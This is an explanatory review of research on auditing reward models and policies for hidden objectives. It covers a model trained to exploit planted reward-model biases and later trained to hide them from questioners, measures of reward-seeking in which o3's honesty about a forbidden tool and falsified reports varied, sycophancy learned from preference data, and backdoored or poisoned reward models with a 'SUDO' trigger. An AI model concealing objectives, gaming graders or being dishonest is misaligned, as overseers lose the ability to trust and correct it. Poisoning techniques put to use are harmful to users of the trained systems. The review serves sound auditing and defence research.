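### The blind audit

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text. One in 10,000 of those sequences was a planted document. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd poem endings to beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

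| Team | Access | Route to the planted documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Features active on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Catalogue of odd behaviours, then related features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Responses the team had begun for the model, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
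| 4 | Conversation through an interface only | None found | 14+ | 70+ |

Once a team found a planted document, it could get the model to list all 52 biases by asking directly about the fictional Oxford study that the documents cited. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It sometimes came close, for example when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average.

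Access to the training data probably made the difference. Team 3 had the weights but only talked to the model, as Team 4 did. It wrote the start of the model's responses, such as a note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned RLHF or reward models (11% in a later test of one such opening), and Team 3 could then search the data for those terms. But there were only four teams, and they differed in size and experience.

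The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but it is unclear how much the autoencoder helped. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which compares texts by meaning and doesn't use the audited model, and a planted document ranked 20th in the results. The autoencoder's features did better on text unrelated to AI. For instance, two features linked to reward model biases were active on over 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in everyday conversations.

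In the same follow-up, the team steered individual features and measured how much each one promoted a biased piece of text, such as the word "chocolate" in a lasagne recipe. Ranking features by the size of this effect found the relevant ones, but for some biases, strengthening the feature made the biased text less likely instead of more likely. The team couldn't explain why. A steering audit that kept only features with positive effects would have missed these.

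### What is rewarded, what is believed and what is pursued

The experiment separates three things that are easy to confuse: what the reward model scores highly, what the policy predicts the reward model will score highly, and what the policy does.

| Behaviour | Reward model scores it highly | Policy believes it earns reward | Policy pursues it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 47 biases, after the documents alone | Not yet in use | Yes | No more than before |
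| One of the 47 biases, after full training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A held-out bias, after full training | No | Yes | Yes |
| A habit from ordinary RLHF | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Finding no biases in a reward model does not show that the policy trained on it has no hidden objective. A perfect audit of the simulated reward model would have found the 47 biases but not the other five. If a real reward model had none of the 52, an audit would have found nothing, and the policy would still have had the objective.

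Language models can form false beliefs of this kind without an experimenter planting them. Researchers have long described reward models as biased towards long answers, and language models train on published research. But the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised padded answers. A policy that acted on its beliefs about reward could lengthen its answers because of the research in its training data, at least until training corrected it.

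A policy that flatters users because flattery scored well in training has a bad habit, but it may have no objective concerning reward models. Marks and colleagues distinguish the two by what the policy does when it learns of a new reward model preference. Only a policy pursuing reward model approval adopts the new behaviour.

### The open replication and Diff Mining

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model in December 2025 from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. A classifier counted how many applicable biases each response exploited, and the team paired the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt with the two lowest. No stage of training had a reward head to steer, yet the model learned to exploit biases that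 the team had held out. A version that only imitated high-scoring responses generalised less well.

The team then trained the model not to reveal its hidden objective when questioned, and it almost stopped doing so, even when the questioner already knew the objective. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had exposed the objective in 1.2% of samples from the original model, and having it complete a passage describing the assistant from outside had exposed it in 11.4%. Both methods failed after the new training.

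The model's activations were more informative. One feature in an existing sparse autoencoder, which had been trained without the planted documents, activated when the model quoted a country's population, recommended a film or added needless decimals, all of which were among the 52 biases. The feature also activated on the planted documents. In the original Llama, though, it responds mainly to chemistry and technical text, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether an auditor who found it would have guessed the objective.

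Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found more by comparing the trained model with the Llama model it started from. For each possible next token v after a text x, they compute

Δ_v(x) = logit_trained(v | x) − logit_original(v | x).

The method lists the tokens that gain most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and the top 100 tokens per position, which produces 30,000 lists. The method doesn't require asking the model about its objective, and the texts don't need to mention it.

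Versions of "AI" dominated the top of the final ranking. "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases, came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The tokens in the ranking pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Using school maths problems instead revealed another bias, towards writing probabilities as odds. Spanish or multilingual text surfaced colour words, which matched a held-out bias about responses in Spanish.

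These tokens are leads that need following up. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" can't tell that the bias concerns nullable types, or whether reward models supposedly reward them, and the team already had the full list of biases when it matched tokens to them. The result also doesn't show whether the model acts on the biases or only believes that reward models have them. Documents about chocolate would probably raise the token "chocolate" even in a model that never acted on them. Running the comparison before and after DPO would show how much that second stage adds. An auditor also needs the earlier version of the model, which may be private for a commercial system.

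### Steering what a model believes about reward

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that needs neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model. It trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The descriptions often get details wrong, but their general themes are more reliable.

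The team gave this tool to an automated auditor and had it investigate the original Anthropic model. The auditor could identify the root cause without seeing any training data, sometimes because a description explicitly mentioned known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text did not reliably help. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases, so an auditor reading only the later layer would have missed the idea connecting them.

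The same tool can also produce a steering vector. A researcher edits the description, reconstructs activations from the original and edited versions, and takes the difference Δ. The intervention is

h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|,

so the dose α is a multiple of the activation's own length.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change which answers Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, treated as rewarded. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but a line of code in the system prompt gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Opus always chose an odd number when that line was absent, but almost always chose an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The team edited the description of the activation at the end of that line, changing the reward for even numbers to a penalty. Steering with the resulting vector produced odd answers more often than steering with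 a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

This is good evidence that information about reward influenced the choice, because the edit swapped "reward" for "penalty" and didn't promote odd numbers directly. It isn't evidence about any real reward model, since the only reward was a line in the prompt. The behaviour was also brittle, and a random vector is a weak control for specificity. More importantly, Opus may have treated the line as an instruction from whoever wrote the system prompt. Changing "reward" to "penalty" would then change the apparent instruction, and Opus would switch to odd numbers without pursuing reward for its own sake.

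### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a test that addresses this problem. It defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. The researchers plant beliefs by training the model on invented documents, as the Anthropic team did, but these beliefs always put the grader in conflict with another authority.

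They make two copies of a model. The first learns that graders reward one way of writing Python loops, the list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The second learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (comprehension rate in the first copy) − (comprehension rate in the second).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. Making comprehensions more prominent should affect both copies about equally and so cancel out of the gap. A model whose objective is to obey its developer no longer has a reason to follow the grader, because the documents put the two in conflict.

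The team applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during this training. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the corresponding gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The grader gap therefore did not grow just because later versions absorbed documents better or were more obedient in general.

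The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. In both tests, the honesty of a late version of o3 depended heavily on whether the planted documents described graders that rewarded honesty or graders that rewarded completion at any cost. An early version was much less sensitive to the documents.

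To check the measure, the team tested models with known tendencies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, which rose to 86 after Redwood Research trained it to hack rewards. Another model with weaker reward-hacking training changed far less. The initial 33-point gap shows that a model can have a sizeable gap without reward-hacking training, so comparing versions of the same model is safer than drawing a conclusion from one number.

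Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may always skip difficult software tests out of habit, which is reward hacking without any reasoning about reward. Another model may be honest only because it expects graders to reward honesty. A reward model audit would look reassuring in the second case because both the rewards and the behaviour are good. The problem would appear only when the model's beliefs about what graders reward changed.

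### Preferences that apply only sometimes

A steering audit that averages over prompts can miss a concept that the reward model rewards on only a few of them. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points for some concept on 2% of prompts and ignores it on the rest. The average effect is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 turns an even choice into a 52.5% preference for the response with the concept, which looks harmless. On the affected prompts, the gap is 5 points and the preference is 99.3%, which a policy could learn to exploit.

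Most of the planted biases have this form, since they concern recipes, Spanish text or code in one programming language. If a bias affects 2% of prompts, an audit of 50 random prompts has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including none of them. With 150 prompts that chance falls to 5%, but the effect averaged over all prompts stays at about 0.1. Reporting the largest effects and the results for each type of prompt would help more than adding prompts to the average.

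Steering the last layer can't show that a reward model rewards a concept only in certain prompts, because with an ordinary reward head the steering slope is essentially the same for every prompt. If a model rewards chocolate only in recipes, its earlier layers must combine "chocolate" with "recipe" before the result reaches the head. To detect this, the auditor has to steer an earlier layer and look at individual prompts, or compare paired texts within each type of prompt.

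### Searching beyond named concepts

An auditor would probably not think to build a concept vector for verses about a poem. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require choosing concepts. They used ten open reward models, including both of the models that Nadaf steered, to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for the models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

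Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One put "LOVE" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own) near the top, while the other put "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked items were mostly words for violence, along with slurs, in the first model and mostly fragments of code in the second. The second model also ranked "homosexuals" below nearly all of the code fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety training data, and that reward models therefore learn to penalise the names themselves.

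A steering audit could have tested for that bias only if somebody had thought of it first. But the search is exhaustive only for one-token answers to the chosen prompts. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers the team switched to an optimisation method that doesn't check them all. The results also depend on the prompt. If the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, "chocolate" might score well even if the reward model has no bias about recipes. A prompt asking for one ingredient to add to a stew would be a better test.

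*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for candidate concepts in a reward model's choices instead. It generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, tested them on altered versions of the text, and grouped the explanations that passed into six possible reward-hacking mechanisms. Fine-tuning on examples that targeted these mechanisms made reward models more robust. The mechanisms are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and an auditor could build a steering vector for each. But if each pair came from a different prompt, a sample of 50 would again have a 36% chance of missing a preference that applies to 2% of prompts.

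### Backdoored reward models

A backdoor is a conditional preference hidden on purpose. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), an attacker alters part of the preference data so that the reward model prefers the harmful response whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The model ranks responses normally when the trigger is absent, so standard accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor.

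The poisoned reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* has a backdoor of this kind, planted through 10% of its training examples and triggered by "SUDO". The study trained a small classifier to distinguish pairs with the trigger from untouched ones, using the difference between the two responses' activations at layer 12. On hh-rlhf pairs, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 54.3% using raw activations. On a set of factual questions, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

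The detection rates are high, but the classifier had trained on examples containing the trigger. It can recognise a known attack in new text. An auditor who receives a suspicious reward model doesn't know the trigger and has no such examples. The features help once the auditor has a candidate trigger, but the experiment doesn't show that the features would find one.

Work on poisoned language models suggests how hard that search is. *ToxScreen* (2026) found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked, by trying candidate strings and ranking them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered it and instead produced strings that break a model's safeguards in general. In the contest described in *Competition Report* (2024), entrants searched for triggers in five poisoned language models, using a public reward model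 to measure how harmful the responses became. None of the 12 valid entries beat the planted triggers.

The candidate-ranking approach would carry over to reward models. An auditor could insert every token in the vocabulary into the prompts of 20 preference pairs and count how many preferences reverse. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this means computing about 5 million scores, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible. The search would find a one-token trigger that works on most prompts, but it could miss a trigger that has several tokens or works only in some contexts.

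Screening the preference data is no easier. *SAFER* showed that a reward model's own features can guide the choice of which labels to corrupt. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) attacked reward models for image generators without using wrong labels. In its poisoned pairs, the preferred image does look better, but subtle changes make the reward model's image encoder associate it with something the attacker wants to promote. People who relabelled the pairs agreed with the original choice 92% of the time. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean pairs, the best statistical filter caught 23.8% of the poisoned ones, and filters based on reward scores caught at most 8.6%. If 1% of a dataset were poisoned, only about one in 22 pairs flagged by the best filter would actually be poisoned.

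### From a reward bias to a test of the policy

If an audit finds that a reward model favours a concept, and controls show that the effect is specific to that concept, then training a policy on the reward model's scores creates pressure to produce more of the concept. The policy can learn to do so only if it sometimes produces the concept during training, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy generates. This is partly why the Anthropic team fine-tuned their model on examples before using reinforcement learning.

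A developer can test whether this pressure changes the policy. If a reward model favours agreement with users who are wrong, the policy should agree with them more often after training than before, and a matched policy trained on an edited reward model should show a smaller increase. Liu and colleagues' policies, trained on original and edited rewards, allow this kind of comparison for length.

An increase would confirm the pressure but not a hidden objective, because the policy may have learned only a habit of agreeing. To test for an objective, the developer has to change what the policy believes about reward while keeping the reward model the same. Højmark and colleagues' paired documents and Marks and colleagues' news articles about new biases both do this. If the policy stops agreeing once it learns that graders penalise agreement, it is following its beliefs about reward. If it keeps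 agreeing, a habit is the better explanation.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines the policy in another way, ranking groups of prompts by how strongly they appear to trigger hidden behaviour. For a reward-hacking version of the open language model OLMo, the group that disclosed automated grading criteria ranked first, far above the harmless groups. As with concept vectors, the method could find the relevant group only because it was already in the pool.

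The same distinction affects what developers should do after an audit. Correcting the reward model should gradually remove a habit, because the behaviour is no longer rewarded. A reward-seeking policy may also stop, but only because it now predicts a different reward, and it could start again if it predicted that the grader had changed or was no longer scoring its outputs. Developers who repair a reward model should therefore measure the grader gap again after retraining, even if the unwanted behaviour has disappeared.

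## Revising safety preference data from reward model features

Developers can also repair a reward model by changing its preference data and retraining it. *SAFER* uses a reward model's features to choose which preference pairs to change. It scores each pair by how strongly safety-related features activate on the two responses. It then flips the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or removes the lowest-scoring ones, and trains new reward models on the changed data.

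### From features to a score for each pair

The team built reward models from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward model's activations three quarters of the way through the network. Because safety data are scarce, they trained it first on 100 million tokens of web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data. They chose sentence endings because they expected safety to show up across a whole sentence more than in single words.

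For each feature i, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses (H⁺) and all the rejected ones (H⁻) and computed

s_i = (H_i⁺ − H_i⁻) / (H_i⁺ + H_i⁻ + C),

where C is the average of H⁺ + H⁻ across features. The constant keeps rarely active features from ranking high. If C is 10, a feature with totals of 790 and 200 scores 0.59, while one with totals of 2 and 0 scores 0.17 instead of 1.

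GPT-4o then read texts that activate the top-ranked features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept the 32 features rated 5. They treated those with a positive s_i as safe and those with a negative s_i as unsafe. For any response, let Φ be the total activation of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and n the number of tokens. The score for a pair is

Φ_chosen / n_chosen − Φ_rejected / n_rejected.

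A high score means the chosen response looks safer than the rejected one, and a negative score means the reverse. Only sentence endings contribute activation, but every token counts towards n, so responses with short sentences tend to get more extreme values.

The labels determine which features count as safe. If most pairs in a dataset favoured refusing harmless questions, features for needless refusal would count as safe, and the method would mark sensibly labelled pairs as noise. A low score therefore means that a pair goes against the dataset's usual pattern, though its label may still be correct.

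### One pair from activations to a decision

In one of the team's examples, a user asks how to use someone else's personal information without getting caught. The chosen response explains how to hide one's tracks, and the rejected one advises against it. The activations below are invented, but they produce the score *SAFER* gives for this pair.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
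| Total activation of safe features | 30 | 70 |
| Total activation of unsafe features | 150 | 6 |
| Φ | −120 | 64 |
| Tokens | 120 | 50 |
| Φ per token | −1.00 | 1.28 |

The pair scores −1.00 − 1.28 = −2.28, so it is worth reading. The chosen response helps with a harmful request, so a reviewer would probably swap the labels. Swapping them would train the reward model to prefer the safer response, while removing the pair would only stop it from training the model to prefer the harmful one. Before swapping them, the reviewer should check what the label was supposed to record. PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and the chosen response may well be the more helpful one.

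Another pair scores lower, at −3.94. The user wants to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The chosen response gives the steps and mentions that the legal position is unclear, while the rejected one refuses. Most reviewers would keep that label. But any cutoff that removes the first pair also removes this one, because the method discards pairs from the lowest score upwards.

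The team shows six pairs with negative scores. The personal-information pair is the only one in which the chosen response clearly helps with something harmful while the rejected one declines. In the pair with the lowest score, −7.26, the user asks for rude phrases and the chosen response is much milder than the rejected one. The team picked these pairs to illustrate features, so they are not a fair sample of what the method removes, but they are a good reason not to relabel pairs automatically.

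### Flipping the labels of high-scoring pairs

In the poisoning experiment, the team flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest scores and trained new reward models. For comparison, they flipped either the same number of random pairs or the pairs that a reward-based method chose by the gap between the two rewards. Before any flipping, the smaller model scored 92.3% on RewardBench's safety section and 89.4% on its chat section, and the larger one scored 94.9% and 89.1%.

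| Model and selection method | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 1B, reward gap | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 1B, feature score | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 3B, random | 94.7 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 3B, reward gap | 93.2 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 3B, feature score | 86.9 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

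Flipping about 510 pairs by feature score lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9.2 points, while flipping ten times as many pairs at random had almost no effect. Random flips leave 95% of the clearest safety examples intact, whereas flipping by feature score reverses all of them, so few strong examples remain to contradict the flipped ones.

The score finds pairs with a large influence on the trained model, so an auditor with time to check only 500 of 102,000 labels could sensibly start with these. An error or sabotage there would do the most damage. A general benchmark would not reveal that damage, because chat accuracy stayed at or above its original level even with 5% of the labels flipped. The reward-based method also found influential pairs, but flipping them brought chat accuracy close to the 50% expected by chance.

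Flipping a label removes a correct example and adds an incorrect one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the original model depended on these pairs. Removing the pairs instead would measure this. If safety accuracy hardly fell, the remaining data would be enough for the model to learn the same preferences.

Training the autoencoder on safety data mattered most when the team flipped few labels. With an autoencoder trained only on web text, flipping 0.5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy only to 91.1%. Flipping 5% lowered it to 73.8%, close to the 71.8% with the full method.

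### Why the features may still have the wrong names

The poisoning result doesn't require the features' names to be right, only that the features separate chosen from rejected responses in a way that carries over to the safety test. For example, GPT-4o describes the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s_i is +0.59, which means it is more active on chosen responses, so the method counts it as safe. The feature may respond to any discussion of harmful material, including refusals that mention it.

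The team checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's. On 500 random features, more than 80% of the ratings were identical and none differed by more than two points. This shows that GPT-4o and people judge the example texts similarly, but not that the texts reveal what the feature does in the reward model. A more direct test would score pairs using 32 features that separate chosen from rejected responses equally well but that GPT-4o considers irrelevant to safety. If flipping those pairs lowered safety accuracy just as much, the feature names would not be contributing to the effect.

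The team also steered feature 3389, which GPT-4o links to refusing harmful requests. In one randomly selected safety pair, the chosen response's reward rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's stayed the same. The average change on text unrelated to safety was only 0.02. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the reward, but it covers only one of the 32 features.

The pair score weights all 32 features equally, even though the reward model may barely use some of them. *IR$^3$* (2026), a method for detecting reward hacking, weights each feature by the dot product of its direction with the reward head, w_r·d_i. It also trains its autoencoder to keep reconstruction errors small along w_r, where they would distort the reward. Weighting the pair score this way would favour features that the head uses. However, at three quarters of the network's depth, w_r·d_i doesn't account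 for what the later layers do with a feature, so steering each feature and measuring the change in reward would give better weights.

### Removing low-scoring pairs

The denoising experiment removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 10% of the pairs. The table gives the new reward models' accuracy on the safety section.

| Share removed | 1B, random | 1B, reward gap | 1B, feature score | 3B, random | 3B, reward gap | 3B, feature score |
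|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.57 | 92.70 | 93.06 | 94.59 | 95.36 | 95.41 |
| 4% | 92.97 | 92.84 | 94.20 | 94.32 | 94.46 | 96.46 |
| 6% | 92.03 | 92.16 | 93.33 | 94.73 | 94.73 | 95.56 |
| 8% | 92.84 | 92.99 | 93.38 | 94.73 | 94.81 | 95.95 |
| 10% | 91.22 | 92.16 | 93.42 | 94.05 | 94.32 | 95.76 |

The feature score did best in all ten comparisons, but the gains were small. At 4%, the best setting, safety accuracy rose by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. Picking the best of five settings on the test itself exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all five, the gains were 1.2 and 1.0 points, or roughly eight of the 740 pairs in RewardBench's safety section. Chat accuracy rose slightly in most cases.

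There are also reasons to doubt the reported numbers. *SAFER* reports the 8% setting a second time, with safety scores of 92.86% and 94.83%, which are almost the same as those for random removal. All ten random-removal scores correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 740, but seven of the ten feature-score results don't. Those seven may be averages over several runs, in which case the table compares averages with single runs. Repeating every method with the same set of random seeds would settle whether the advantage is real.

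Even a solid gain wouldn't show that the removed labels were wrong. Removing pairs like the one about the cartoon GIF could make a reward model favour refusals more, which would help on dangerous requests and hurt on harmless ones that sound dangerous. RewardBench's safety section contains both kinds, so reporting results separately for each would show this trade-off. The team acknowledges that heavier removal discards rare but informative borderline cases. People could also relabel removed and randomly chosen pairs without knowing which were which. If they disagreed with the original label much more often on the removed pairs, the score would be finding errors.

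### Training a policy on revised data

The team retrained only reward models and lists the models' small size as a limitation. No later study appears to have applied the pair score to a newer reward model or trained a policy on the revised data. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the same team, used the feature score s_i to edit a reward model's weights, not its data. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small reward model from sparse autoencoder features and uses it to filter newly generated responses, which then train a policy with DPO. It does not revise existing labels.

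*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the closest test of how revised data affects a policy. After DPO training, the language model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant response and the earlier refusal across 150 such prompts. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity between that average vector and each pair's chosen-minus-rejected difference in activations.

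Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels instead cut it by 78% but slightly reduced mathematical accuracy. Both edits made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Ranking pairs with a language model judge or a gradient-based method worked less well at 30,000 pairs, although both did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

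Goodfire interprets the larger effect of swapping as a sign that the labels were systematically wrong. In the top-ranked examples, the chosen response complies with a crude or explicit request that the rejected one refuses. But swapping such pairs adds thousands of examples in which the refusal is preferred, which would reduce compliance whether or not the original labels were wrong. In the poisoning experiment, the flipped labels were mostly right, and flipping them still changed the model.

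### When no small set of pairs is responsible

Ranking pairs helps only if some pairs contribute much more to the problem than others. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied Goodfire's method to sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B and found otherwise. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. DPO training raised that rate from 12% to 32%, and removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs barely lowered the rate.

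A reviewer checking pairs for sycophancy would have approved this dataset. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false claim, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. For true claims, the endorsing response was chosen 87.3% of the time.

The problem came from which models wrote the responses. In about half the dataset, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping all of its labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy rates.

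These experiments suggest checking which models wrote the responses as well as scoring individual pairs. In the OLMo 2 experiment, dropping every pair with a response from any of four models reduced harmful compliance by 84%, more than removing or swapping the top-ranked pairs did. The experiments used DPO, so they don't show that a reward model would learn sycophancy from the same pairs.
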